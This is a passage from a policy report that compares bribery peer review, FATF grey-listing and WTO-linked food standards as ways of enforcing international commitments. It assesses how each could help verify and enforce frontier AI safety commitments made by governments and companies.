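Jongen surveyed nearly everyone who had taken part in the Working Group between January 2014 and June 2015, and 74 of the 192 people replied. She also carried out 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020. About 76% of those who answered the question thought the group put pressure on governments to a large extent or completely, but only 51% thought it mobilised public pressure to that degree. Of the 61 national delegates who answered a question about their own position, 90% felt under pressure to carry out the recommendations they had received.

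Delegates talked most about the threat of a repeat evaluation, which takes officials in several ministries away from their normal work. One described it as "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us". In several cases the threat alone led a government to make at least a minimal effort.

The pressure often affects only the people who attend the meetings. A delegate from a justice ministry doesn't want to return to Paris with nothing to report, but colleagues in the finance ministry may barely have heard of the Working Group. When one delegate told their government about a negative report, it "hardly caused a stir".

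Enforcement has therefore been mixed. Jongen cites an OECD count in which 21 of the 44 countries then in the group had never concluded a foreign bribery case. Transparency International counted only four active enforcers in 2020, down from seven in 2018. Jongen mostly blames a lack of political will. Governments have reasons to protect their exporters, and voters seldom notice a bribe paid abroad. Even countries with a long record of enforcement can pull back. In February 2025 President Trump ordered American prosecutors to pause new cases under the country's foreign bribery law. They resumed work that June under narrower guidelines, but the Working Group had no penalty that could have stopped him.

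Jongen says that she studied perceptions and can make no causal claims. Most of the people she surveyed did not reply, and delegates who spend several weeks a year on peer review have some reason to think it useful. There is very little evidence on whether peer review leads companies to pay fewer bribes. Jongen points to one exception, a survey experiment in Vietnam by Jensen and Malesky, which found less bribery among multinationals subject to the convention than among those from countries outside it. This finding is about the convention as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of peer review.

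### When a government can choose its own recommendations

The United Nations reviews the human rights record of every member state about every five years through the Universal Periodic Review. The government under review submits a report and answers questions at a public meeting of about three and a half hours. Any other member may make recommendations. The government then announces which ones it accepts and merely "notes" the rest.

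This is almost the reverse of consensus minus one. A government can accept vague recommendations, or ones it has already met, and still finish the review with a long list of things it has agreed to do. The loose procedure probably helps explain why nearly every country takes part, including many that would never let foreign officials question their prosecutors. Even so, the United States stayed away from its own review in November 2025.

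Politics also affects who criticises whom. According to research Jongen cites, governments criticise their strategic partners less often but are more receptive to criticism from them. Partners may therefore be too gentle as reviewers, but a government can more easily dismiss a review by its rivals.

Some peer reviews put more pressure on officials than others. Researchers who surveyed and interviewed participants in five peer reviews found that the best explanations were the review's institutional design and whether participants accepted pressure as part of the process. They found that neither the policy area, the host organisation nor the examiners' expertise explained the variation, and nor did whether participants thought peer review a legitimate way to monitor governments.

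Legitimacy may still affect what happens after a review. In *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, Carraro and Jongen used a survey and 43 interviews to study the Universal Periodic Review and another UN review. They treat a review's authority as resting on participants' belief that it is legitimate, and regard that authority as crucial to the review having any effect. The finding about institutions is fairly encouraging for anyone designing a review of AI commitments, because governments can choose the rules but not how controversial the subject is.

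### The Hiroshima reports

The closest equivalent in AI applies to companies and other organisations. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed an eleven-action code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. They later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations were applying it, and the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025.

Organisations that choose to take part answer structured questions about their work on the eleven actions. The questions cover how an organisation identifies and manages risks, reports incidents, shares information, governs itself and marks AI-generated content, and what safety research it does. The OECD then publishes the answers on its website, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

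The OECD published reports from 19 organisations in April 2025 and eventually received 25 in the first round. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu, NTT and Salesforce (OECD, 2025).

Nobody checks whether the answers are true. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that the OECD lists participants under the Hiroshima brand but stresses that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The process has no examiners, visits or recommendations, and participants don't debate one another's reports before publication. In September 2025 the OECD announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but it was summarising the developers' own accounts.

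The answers are also hard to compare. UDLAP, a Mexican university, notes that most first-round reports described risk management in general terms and contained few numbers. Organisations also chose to cover different topics. This flexibility helps very different organisations take part, but it makes it difficult to tell which are doing better.

Reporting may still help an organisation coordinate internally, though this does not reveal whether it has broken a commitment. According to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants found reporting useful for internal coordination. Jongen heard something similar about the bribery questionnaire, which brings together officials who might otherwise never discuss the subject.

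In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with simpler questions, separate questions for developers and for organisations that only use AI, and new material on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The OECD (2026) listed more than fifty organisations that had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, a preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. The list did not include Anthropic, which had reported in the first round, or any leading Chinese developer.

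The OECD will use the reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next full analysis. It has begun publishing early findings from them, first in *Inside AI risk management* and then in *Governing agentic AI*. Wider participation makes the framework more representative of the AI industry, but it reveals little more about the few companies building frontier models. Reviewing those companies would require asking fewer participants much harder questions.

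### Joint testing

Some governments now employ people who could serve as examiners. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together public bodies that test AI models. Its founding members in November 2024 came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

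The members run joint tests. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on answering from a given text without inventing things, and on performance in several languages. A later exercise tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. In 2025 the network tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

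These exercises are mainly a check on testing methods. Institutes in different countries examine the same model to find out whether they get the same result and, if not, why. The early exercises used models that anyone could download, so no company had to grant access or risked failing.

A serious peer review would depend on examiners agreeing on how to test models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) says that small changes in the wording of a test can significantly change how a model performs. If British and Japanese examiners got different results from the same American model, the American government could reasonably ignore both.

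The network has no authority to demand access to a model or to judge whether a company has kept a promise. In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories say the network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare across countries, but they give it no new powers.

### What an examiner could check

Suppose two governments sent examiners to review how well AI commitments were being kept in a country with a leading developer. The examiners could establish some facts with little more than a web browser, but others would stay hidden even after a good visit.

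| Subject | What an examiner could check today | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Whether the company has published one, what it contains and how it has changed | Whether staff follow it when a release is urgent |
| Testing before release | The company's published results, and the records of any public institute that had access | Whether the company left out bad results, or changed the model after the test |
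| Incidents | Whether the company reported an incident that victims or journalists also know about | Incidents that nobody outside the company noticed |
| Use inside the company | General descriptions, and what employees are willing to say | Which unreleased models are running, what they can do and what they have access to |
| Security of model weights | Published policies, and certificates or audit reports if the company shares them | Whether the defences would stop a capable attacker, and whether a theft has already happened |

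The most worrying failures could easily come from the last two rows. While a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may have no product to test and no public report to read. Examiners would have to inspect security in confidence and publish only a conclusion, which readers would have to take on trust.

Testing a model before release provides only limited evidence that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues explain that nobody can anticipate every way in which a model might cause harm, and Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. They also report Righetti's argument that low test scores are stronger evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. A model that can't answer difficult biology questions is probably no help to someone building a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. An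 examiner could therefore usefully confirm that a test took place, but not that the release was safe.

Bribery examiners face some of the same problems, because bribes are secret too. They get around this partly by concentrating on the government, asking what prosecutors did about each allegation that reached them rather than trying to discover every bribe.

### Reviewing governments when companies made the promises

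Peer review examines states, while most of the detailed promises on frontier AI come from companies. It could still work for AI, because the bribery convention also mostly concerns the conduct of companies, which governments promise to police.

A review of AI could work the same way. Examiners would ask whether the government has set a standard for frontier developers, whether a public institute can test models before release, and whether anyone inspects developers' security and their internal use of models. They would ask how many incident reports the government received last year and what it did about them. They could check whether it has opened the confidential channel for whistleblowers that governments promised in Paris. The government could answer these questions without publishing any company's secrets.

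Peer review is difficult here because governments have promised so little. The bribery examiners can criticise a country for failing to prosecute because it agreed to do so. No government has agreed internationally to inspect frontier developers, so a reviewer could not find a government in breach of its commitments for never inspecting them. The simplest fix would be another non-binding text in which governments promise to supervise whether companies keep their promises, and to let other governments examine how they do it.

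Suitable examiners would also be hard to find. Nearly any member of the bribery group can supply an experienced prosecutor, but few governments employ people who can judge a frontier model. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, and neither country would readily show the other how its companies protect model weights. A review of the United States by countries such as Britain and Japan would be more realistic, but because they are close US partners, it might suffer from the same politeness seen in the Universal Periodic Review.

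### The four questions for frontier AI

*Is the duty precise enough to be broken?* Only parts of it are. An examiner could determine whether a company had published a framework or a government had opened a whistleblower channel, but not whether a developer had set its thresholds at the right level. Review can make duties more precise over time. The Working Group on Bribery develops its own standards from one round to the next and applies them to countries it reviewed before those standards existed. An AI group could develop a standard for a phrase like "appropriate" testing in the same way, if its members agreed on what the phrase means.

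Outsiders could detect most breaches by governments, provided that the review included a visit and interviews and the country could not veto the report. Breaches by companies are harder to detect. Examiners can see a company's documents, but not its internal use of AI or its security, unless a national authority has the power to inspect them and is willing to share what it found. The Hiroshima reports don't help, because an organisation that had broken the code could omit the breach from its report.

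Peer review mostly cannot impose a penalty that the offender is unable to avoid. Bad publicity and repeat evaluations are a nuisance for officials, but a determined government can put up with both. A public warning about a country's companies is a stronger penalty, though it works only if customers can buy elsewhere. British exporters competed with firms from many countries, whereas a bank that wants the most capable AI model has only a handful of suppliers and may well ignore a warning about one of them.

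Some governments would probably be willing to review one another. Reviews cost little, and they are easier to accept when every country that reviews others is also reviewed. But neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Declaration, and a review of frontier AI that left out both would miss most of the frontier developers. America's allies also depend on its models, so they would have reason to review it leniently.

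## Blacklists: how a non-binding financial standard came to carry penalties

The bribery examiners' strongest measure is a public warning to take care with a country's companies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes similar warnings three times a year, and governments work hard to avoid them. The G7 set up FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and it now also deals with the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its standard is a set of 40 Recommendations for governments, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

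The Recommendations are not legally binding. Governments do not ratify them, and no court can rule on a breach. Even so, FATF's global network includes more than 200 jurisdictions (countries, and territories with their own financial laws, such as the Cayman Islands), although FATF itself has only 40 members (FATF, 2026). Most of the others belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standard.

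### The first blacklist

FATF's members at first relied on peer review and rejected a blacklist. But in June 2000, after reviewing 29 jurisdictions outside the group, FATF named 15 as "non-cooperative", including the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, the Philippines, Russia and Nauru. It named eight more in 2001. Members told their banks to take special care with customers from these places, and FATF could call for tougher countermeasures against any jurisdiction that still refused to act.

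By October 2006 all 23 had changed their laws enough for FATF to take them off the list. That record may overstate the list's effect, because FATF itself decided what was enough and some governments had other reasons to give in. Nauru, for instance, faced a separate American embargo.

The process was also one-sided, because FATF never applied it to its own members. The IMF, to which nearly every country belongs, disliked this. FATF stopped adding names after 2001 and worked with the IMF and the World Bank on a common method for assessing every country, including its own members. Russia left the blacklist in 2002 and joined FATF the following year.

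### How a country gets onto the grey list

The process behind FATF's present lists, which date from 2010, starts with peer reviews called mutual evaluations. Assessors visit a country and give it 51 marks. Forty rate how well its laws match each Recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. The other 11 rate how well the system works in practice, from high to low, on matters such as confiscating criminals' assets. FATF added these effectiveness marks in 2013 because a country could pass all the right laws and never use them.

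South Africa went through every later stage. Its evaluation report, published in October 2021, gave it failing marks on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, just enough to trigger a closer review in that round of evaluations. It then had a year to fix the problems, a stage that FATF's explainer *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* calls the observation period. Parliament passed two amending laws in December 2022, slightly too late. In February 2023 the government committed to a 22-point action plan, and FATF put the country on the grey list.

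South African officials then reported their progress three times a year to a regional group of experts. After a team visited to check that the reforms would last, FATF's members agreed by consensus to remove the country. FATF (2025) announced the decision that October, along with the removal of Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria.

A grey-listed government has promised to cooperate. The blacklist is for countries with more serious failings, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks other governments to apply countermeasures to Iran and North Korea, and to make banks carry out extra checks on business with Myanmar (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). The grey list changes often. In 2026 FATF added Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and removed six countries, including Bulgaria and Monaco. At its October meeting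 it also warned Vietnam about slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

### How the list reaches a bank

FATF has no authority over banks, so national regulators pass its lists on to them. After the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) told financial institutions to consider FATF's view of the listed countries when reviewing their policies. New Zealand's equivalent notice, the Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), told firms to keep up to date with the grey list.

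Banks take such notices seriously because regulators can punish them for weak controls. HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012, partly for letting Mexican drug cartels launder money through its accounts. A bank dealing with a customer in a grey-listed country may therefore ask for more documents about who owns the business and where the money came from. These checks take staff time, so if the customer brings in little revenue, closing the account is cheaper. Bankers call closing accounts for this reason de-risking.

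The most damaging closures involve correspondent accounts, which banks hold with one another to make payments abroad. A small country's banks may have only a few.

The penalty for being grey-listed comes from domestic banking law, which was already binding, and from thousands of private decisions about whether a customer is worth the trouble. Grey-listing itself does not formally restrict any transaction. FATF wrote the standard and the list but never had to obtain powers of its own.

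### Does listing cost a country money?

Estimates of how much listing reduces financial flows vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, found a very large fall in money coming into listed countries. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a much smaller one. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found a substantial fall in bank lending. Kida and Paetzold also review older work, including studies by Kudrle and by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, and much of it found small effects or none.

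| Study | Data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | Cross-border bank business of 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Monthly counts of payments over SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | Cross-border bank lending to 39 countries, ten of them listed, 2010–2015 | Down by about 15–16% |
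| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows to 89 mostly emerging and developing economies, 2000–2017 | Down by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Inflows down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP; 40–70% of the loss recovered after delisting |

Kida and Paetzold measured each quarter's flows against that quarter's GDP, so the 7.6% fall in inflows is only about 1.9% of a year's GDP. They used lasso, a machine learning technique, to choose which of many global and domestic conditions to control for. In a simpler before-and-after comparison, they found that inflows recovered after the first shock. Money flowing out of the country also fell by around 3% of GDP at the time of listing, which offset part of the loss.

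Lagarda and Verastegui also used machine learning to choose controls, and they compared flows just before and just after FATF announced its decision. This comparison captures the effect of the announcement but misses some earlier losses, since a bank that reads a bad evaluation may cut its exposure a year before any listing. They found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

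Morse's lending result did not hold up in a larger sample. Other researchers reran her model and found that missing data on the control variables had left only ten of the 47 listed countries in the sample. When they removed the controls but kept the same sample, they got almost the same result. When they included all 135 countries for which they had lending figures, the estimated fall shrank to between 2 and 3% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The large effect seems to have depended on which countries had complete data. They also found no significant fall in foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid.

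They also suggested why the true effect might be small. Banks have to consult dozens of lists, some of which conflict, and they buy detailed profiles of individual customers from specialist companies. A bank that already knows who owns a Nigerian exporter gains little information from FATF's monitoring of Nigeria.

The studies also differ in other ways that matter. Annual figures can hide a fall that lasts only two quarters, and Kida and Paetzold's data include the years of the first blacklist, which was harsher than the modern grey list. FATF also lists countries with weak institutions, which might deter investors even without a listing. The payments data are probably the most convincing because they come closest to what banks do. They suggest a real but moderate cost, so a government weighing the risk of grey-listing shouldn't plan on a loss of 7.6% of GDP.

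Governments still fear being listed by FATF. They hire consultants to prepare for evaluations and pass laws to stay off the list, and one official compared the prospect of a listing to a gun to the head. A threat can change policy if the people facing it believe it, whether or not markets would have penalized a listed country. FATF has had a quarter of a century to build the reputation that helps make its threat believable, and a new list in another field would start without that reputation.

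### Laws changed more than conduct

Morse also found that listed countries were faster than unlisted ones to criminalize terrorist financing as FATF requires. The late rush in South Africa's parliament fits that finding. Both are evidence only about passing laws, which is the easiest part of the standard to comply with.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested what happens afterwards in *Global Shell Games* (2014). FATF's standard requires countries to ensure that the authorities can find out who really owns a company. Otherwise criminals can hide behind a shell company, which exists on paper but does no business. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up companies discreetly, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries.

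Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Some emails mentioned FATF's rules, but this did not make firms more likely to follow them. Other emails came from people who looked like corrupt officials. Fewer firms answered those, but the ones that did were no more careful. Nearly all the countries involved had accepted the standard, so these results are strong evidence of paper compliance.

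In the experiment, however, firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands asked for identification far more often than firms in the United States and Britain. Several of those havens had been on the first blacklist, while the United States and Britain had never been blacklisted, so FATF's pressure may have changed how firms behaved where it was applied. But havens also tend to license the firms that set up companies, and that alone could explain the difference. The experiment is also more than a decade old, and it measured emailed replies rather than companies actually formed, so a firm could still have asked for a passport later.

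Hardly anyone has measured whether any of this reduces crime. Participants at an industry summit in October 2026 heard that firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compliance but the preventive effect "goes unmeasured", according to the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026).

### Strong states and weak ones

Critics have long complained that the lists fall mainly on weak states. The lists include some rich places, such as Kuwait and Monaco, and FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa. But it has never listed the United States, whose treatment is the best test of whether the same rules apply to everyone.

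In December 2026, FATF published an evaluation of the United States based on a visit that March (FATF, 2026). American laws passed on 30 of the 40 Recommendations, and the system scored well on nine of the 11 measures of effectiveness. The assessors rated it "Low" on the other two: supervising professionals such as lawyers and estate agents, and knowing who owns companies. The United States had received the same mark for knowing who owns companies in 2016 (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*).

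Between the two evaluations, the United States began to fix the ownership problem and then stopped. A law that took effect in January 2024 required companies to tell FinCEN who owned them, and about 15 million domestic companies did. The Trump administration suspended the requirement for domestic companies in March 2025 and abolished it in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The original rule would have covered 32 million companies. FATF's assessors estimated that the new rule would cover fewer than 12,000 foreign companies a year. FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about Americans.

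FATF placed the United States in "enhanced follow-up", which means more frequent reports and a three-year list of things to fix, but no grey-listing. The decision is consistent with FATF's scoring rules, though it looks like favouritism. The test that South Africa met required 20 failing marks on the Recommendations, and the United States had ten. But the test only counts failings, and gives no extra weight to those in the world's largest financial system. American officials showed little shame. The Treasury announced the results in November under a headline about FATF recognising how effective the American system was.

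Russia's case shows a different limit on blacklisting. FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stands. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia as well, but a listing needs consensus, and the members include China, India and Saudi Arabia, which have kept close relations with Moscow. FATF also has a reasonable technical ground for hesitating, because the lists are meant to reflect weak financial controls rather than military aggression. Russia can no longer attend FATF meetings, but it has avoided the penalty that FATF imposes on countries with much smaller economies.

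### Harm to charities and poor countries

The harm often reaches people who have nothing to do with money laundering. A bank that leaves a poor country cuts off exporters who need trade finance and families who depend on money from relatives abroad. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research linking grey-listing to lower development aid. They also cite other researchers who argue that grey-listing traps developing countries in cycles of superficial reform.

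Banks delay or refuse charities' transfers to conflict zones, and some governments have used FATF's standard on terrorist financing as an excuse to control charities. In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. Ministers justified the law partly by citing FATF's criticisms. Turkish campaigners pointed out that prosecutors brought terrorism charges very freely.

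FATF has accepted much of this criticism. It started a project on unintended consequences in 2021, and in 2023 it rewrote its Recommendation on non-profits to call for measures proportionate to the risk. In 2025 it changed another Recommendation to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers. In June 2026, FATF added an exemption so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid.

Since 2024 FATF has also changed which countries it reviews for possible listing, giving priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It reviews the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and allows them up to two years of observation. The new rules are fairer to poor countries, but they keep the consensus requirement, so they don't make it easier to list Russia.

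### Copying FATF for AI

In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar proposes that the Hiroshima AI Process should grow as FATF did. Both began in the G7. FATF later brought in China, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and Shankar hopes a small AI group could expand the same way, with regional bodies adapting its standards to local risks.

The proposal relies mostly on national agencies. FATF encouraged every country to set up a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives and investigates banks' reports of suspicious payments. Shankar suggests that public AI safety institutes could become the equivalent. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out that banks are legally required to report to their financial intelligence unit, while many AI institutes still depend on what companies agree to show them.

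Shankar is doubtful about lists. He suggests that governments might limit access to advanced AI, or to the cloud computing behind it, in countries where its use seems risky, but says that the G7 would first have to agree on much more of its AI policy. These limits would also miss most of the problem, because they would penalise countries for how they use AI, while the promises made in Seoul and Paris are mainly about how companies build it.

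*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each jurisdiction regulates its AI developers properly. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, much as the European Union bans fish from states it has listed for illegal fishing. They might also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. Like the bribery reviews, certification would assess a government's supervision rather than each company's conduct.

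Very few governments host a frontier developer, so few would be candidates for such a list today. If listing a country required consensus, the United States and China could each block their own listing or that of a friendly government. A body that had neither as a member could list either one, but it would have to ask its members' companies to cut back on American or Chinese AI.

The list would have more force against a country that wanted to attract developers with light regulation. FATF has always had the most leverage over places that depend on foreign business, such as the Cayman Islands, which need foreign banks. A Gulf state hosting large data centres for foreign companies is in a similar position because it needs American chips and foreign customers.

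### Who would do the work of the banks?

A list of companies would avoid some of these problems, because it could name one careless developer without condemning its country. It would still need private firms willing to treat a listed developer worse. Banks treat customers in FATF-listed countries worse because they fear their own regulators and because losing a customer in a small country does them little harm.

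Insurers look promising as enforcers because they already price risk. Some are trying to limit their exposure to AI even without a list. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A listing could give insurers a simple reason to raise a developer's premiums. But the largest developers can set money aside and insure themselves, so insurers would have more influence over the businesses that use a listed company's models.

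Cloud providers could do far more damage to a developer, since it can't train anything without computing power. They also have the worst conflict of interest. Google trains its own frontier models and owns part of Anthropic, Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI run their own data centres, which no outsider could switch off. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very capable models. The proposal would have given providers something like a bank's duty to know its customers, but only for foreign customers.

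Investors can sell quickly, and AI developers that don't yet make a profit need investors' money. However, investors who bought shares in a company because it was racing to build powerful AI may not mind a report that it is moving too fast. They would care more if being blacklisted led to lawsuits or lost contracts.

All three groups would need a legal reason to act, as banks have. Financial regulators could supply one without waiting for an AI treaty, by telling banks and insurers to run extra checks before relying on models from a listed developer. Banks and insurers are large customers and are used to this kind of instruction, but they would still have to find another model that was good enough.

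### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon put Anthropic, a leading AI developer, on a blacklist of sorts by designating it a supply-chain risk, which lets officials exclude it from defence contracts. The reasons had little to do with safety promises. Congress created these powers mainly to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, but this dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

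The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

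This was a national procurement decision and followed no agreed standard, so it says little about how well an international list would work. It does show how a government can use a list that it controls. The Pentagon imposed a real cost on a company for trying to limit what its models would do. The reasoning also sits awkwardly with the Paris Declaration, in which developers promised to be able to shut down the models they control, because a company that can shut down a model can obviously influence it. (The US Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, gives Washington another such tool.)

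FATF offers some protection against this sort of misuse. It publishes its criteria and the evaluation behind each listing, and many governments have to agree to the listing. The same consensus rule that protects Russia would have made it very hard for one member to list a company over a contract dispute.

### The four questions for frontier AI

AI duties are not yet precise enough to support a blacklist. FATF's assessors work from a handbook of nearly 200 pages on how to mark each Recommendation. Nothing comparable exists for AI, and the common evaluation framework promised in Paris has no deadline. Assessors could start with the questions that peer reviewers would ask about a government's supervision of developers, and turn the answers into marks. The marks would have to cover effectiveness, because otherwise countries would pass good AI laws without enforcing them.

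*Can outsiders see a breach?* Outsiders could see whether a government had failed to regulate, but FATF's timetable would be much too slow for AI. Its current round of evaluations will take nearly six years, and a country with a bad report usually has another year before any listing. A developer can release several generations of models in that time. An AI body would need to review countries with frontier developers every year, which is practical because there are so few of them. It would also need a quick procedure for serious incidents.

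A small or medium-sized country that depended on foreign chips, cloud services or investment could struggle to avoid economic harm from a listing. The evidence from finance suggests that the harm would be moderate and that much of the pressure would come from fear of being listed. The United States and China could avoid most of the harm because they have their own developers, chips and capital, and other countries need their models. Listing a company might do more harm than listing a country, but only after regulators had given insurers, banks and other customers a reason to care whether a company was listed.

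The governments best able to impose that penalty have little wish to impose it on themselves. American officials shrugged off a second "Low" rating from a body their government had helped found, in a field where Washington usually leads the pressure on other countries. They would hardly let a new AI body list the United States because of OpenAI or Google. They might well support a list of countries that attract developers with lax rules, once the United States had rules of its own that developers could avoid by moving.

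## Market access: compliance as a condition of sale

Grey-listing relies on banks to act on their own view of the risk. Governments can apply pressure more directly by closing their markets to products or firms that don't meet a stated standard. Such conditions have turned several voluntary standards into requirements that exporters can't ignore. In some cases, trade law refers to the standard, and governments must justify departing from it. In others, a large importer writes the standard into its own law and applies it to everyone selling there, as the European Union did with fish and is now doing with frontier AI.

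### Sardines, beef and the WTO

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization have run the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards, since 1963. Governments do not have to adopt these standards, but two agreements that came into force with the World Trade Organization in 1995 made ignoring them risky.

Under the agreement on food safety, a government's rules are presumed lawful if they follow Codex, and the government needs a scientific risk assessment if it wants stricter rules. The agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers matters such as labelling, doesn't name Codex. It requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their product rules, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim.

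In 2001 Peru challenged a European regulation on canned fish under the technical barriers agreement. Since 1989 the regulation had reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the Mediterranean and the north-east Atlantic. Peru canned a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex standard also reserved the plain name for *Sardina pilchardus*, but it let canners sell twenty other species as "X sardines", where X could be a country, a region or the species. The WTO's judges decided the case, known as EC–Sardines, in 2002.

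1. They first held that the regulation was the kind of product rule the agreement covers, because it was compulsory and fixed how firms could name their product.
2. Europe objected that nobody had shown that Codex members adopted the standard by consensus. The judges replied that a relevant standard doesn't need consensus.
3. Europe had not used the standard as a basis for its regulation. A rule can't be based on a standard that it contradicts, and Europe forbade names such as "Pacific sardines" that Codex allowed.
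4. That left the question of whether the standard suited Europe's aims, such as protecting consumers from confusion. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, ruled that Peru had to prove that it did, and found that Peru had done so. The evidence did not establish that Europeans thought of only one species as sardines, and a label with "Pacific" on it would tell them the difference.

In 2003 Europe changed its law to let canners sell other species as sardines if the label included the scientific name. Without the WTO agreement, Peru could only have complained that Europe was ignoring a voluntary standard.

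The EC–Hormones dispute over beef had already shown the limits of this effect. Europe has refused beef from cattle treated with growth hormones since the 1980s. In 1995 Codex voted 33 to 29 to adopt standards that treated five of the hormones as safe when used properly, and the United States and Canada then challenged the ban. The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that a rule based on Codex need not conform to it, and that governments may choose a higher level of protection than Codex provides. Europe still lost, because its scientific evidence did not deal specifically enough with hormone residues in meat. But it kept the ban, even though the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year for a decade, until the two sides settled.

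In both cases the defending government wanted to be stricter than Codex. WTO law helps exporters challenge excessive rules, but it doesn't make any government meet the Codex minimum at home. If trade law treated an international AI safety standard in the same way, the standard would mostly restrain strict regulators. A developer could ask its government to challenge a European rule for going too far, but a country with no AI rules couldn't be challenged for lacking them. The standard might still encourage cautious governments to regulate, since a country that copied it would have a strong legal defence.

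Today's AI texts probably wouldn't qualify as international standards under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to recognise a definition as an international standard because the organisation behind it was not open to every WTO member. The G7 isn't either, so its code of conduct has the same problem. The agreement also covers only goods, and most customers buy access to a frontier model as a service. Giving standards legal consequences can also harm the body that sets them, as Shaffer and Pollack warned. Votes at Codex, the international food standards body, became much more contentious after WTO rules gave its standards legal weight in 1995. In 2012 its members approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

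### Yellow and red cards for fishing

In 2001 FAO members adopted a voluntary plan against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. It sets out what governments should do, such as controlling boats that fly their flag and inspecting foreign boats in port, but has no penalties. The EU, the world's largest importer of seafood, then used the plan's definition of illegal fishing in Regulation 1005/2008, which took effect in January 2010.

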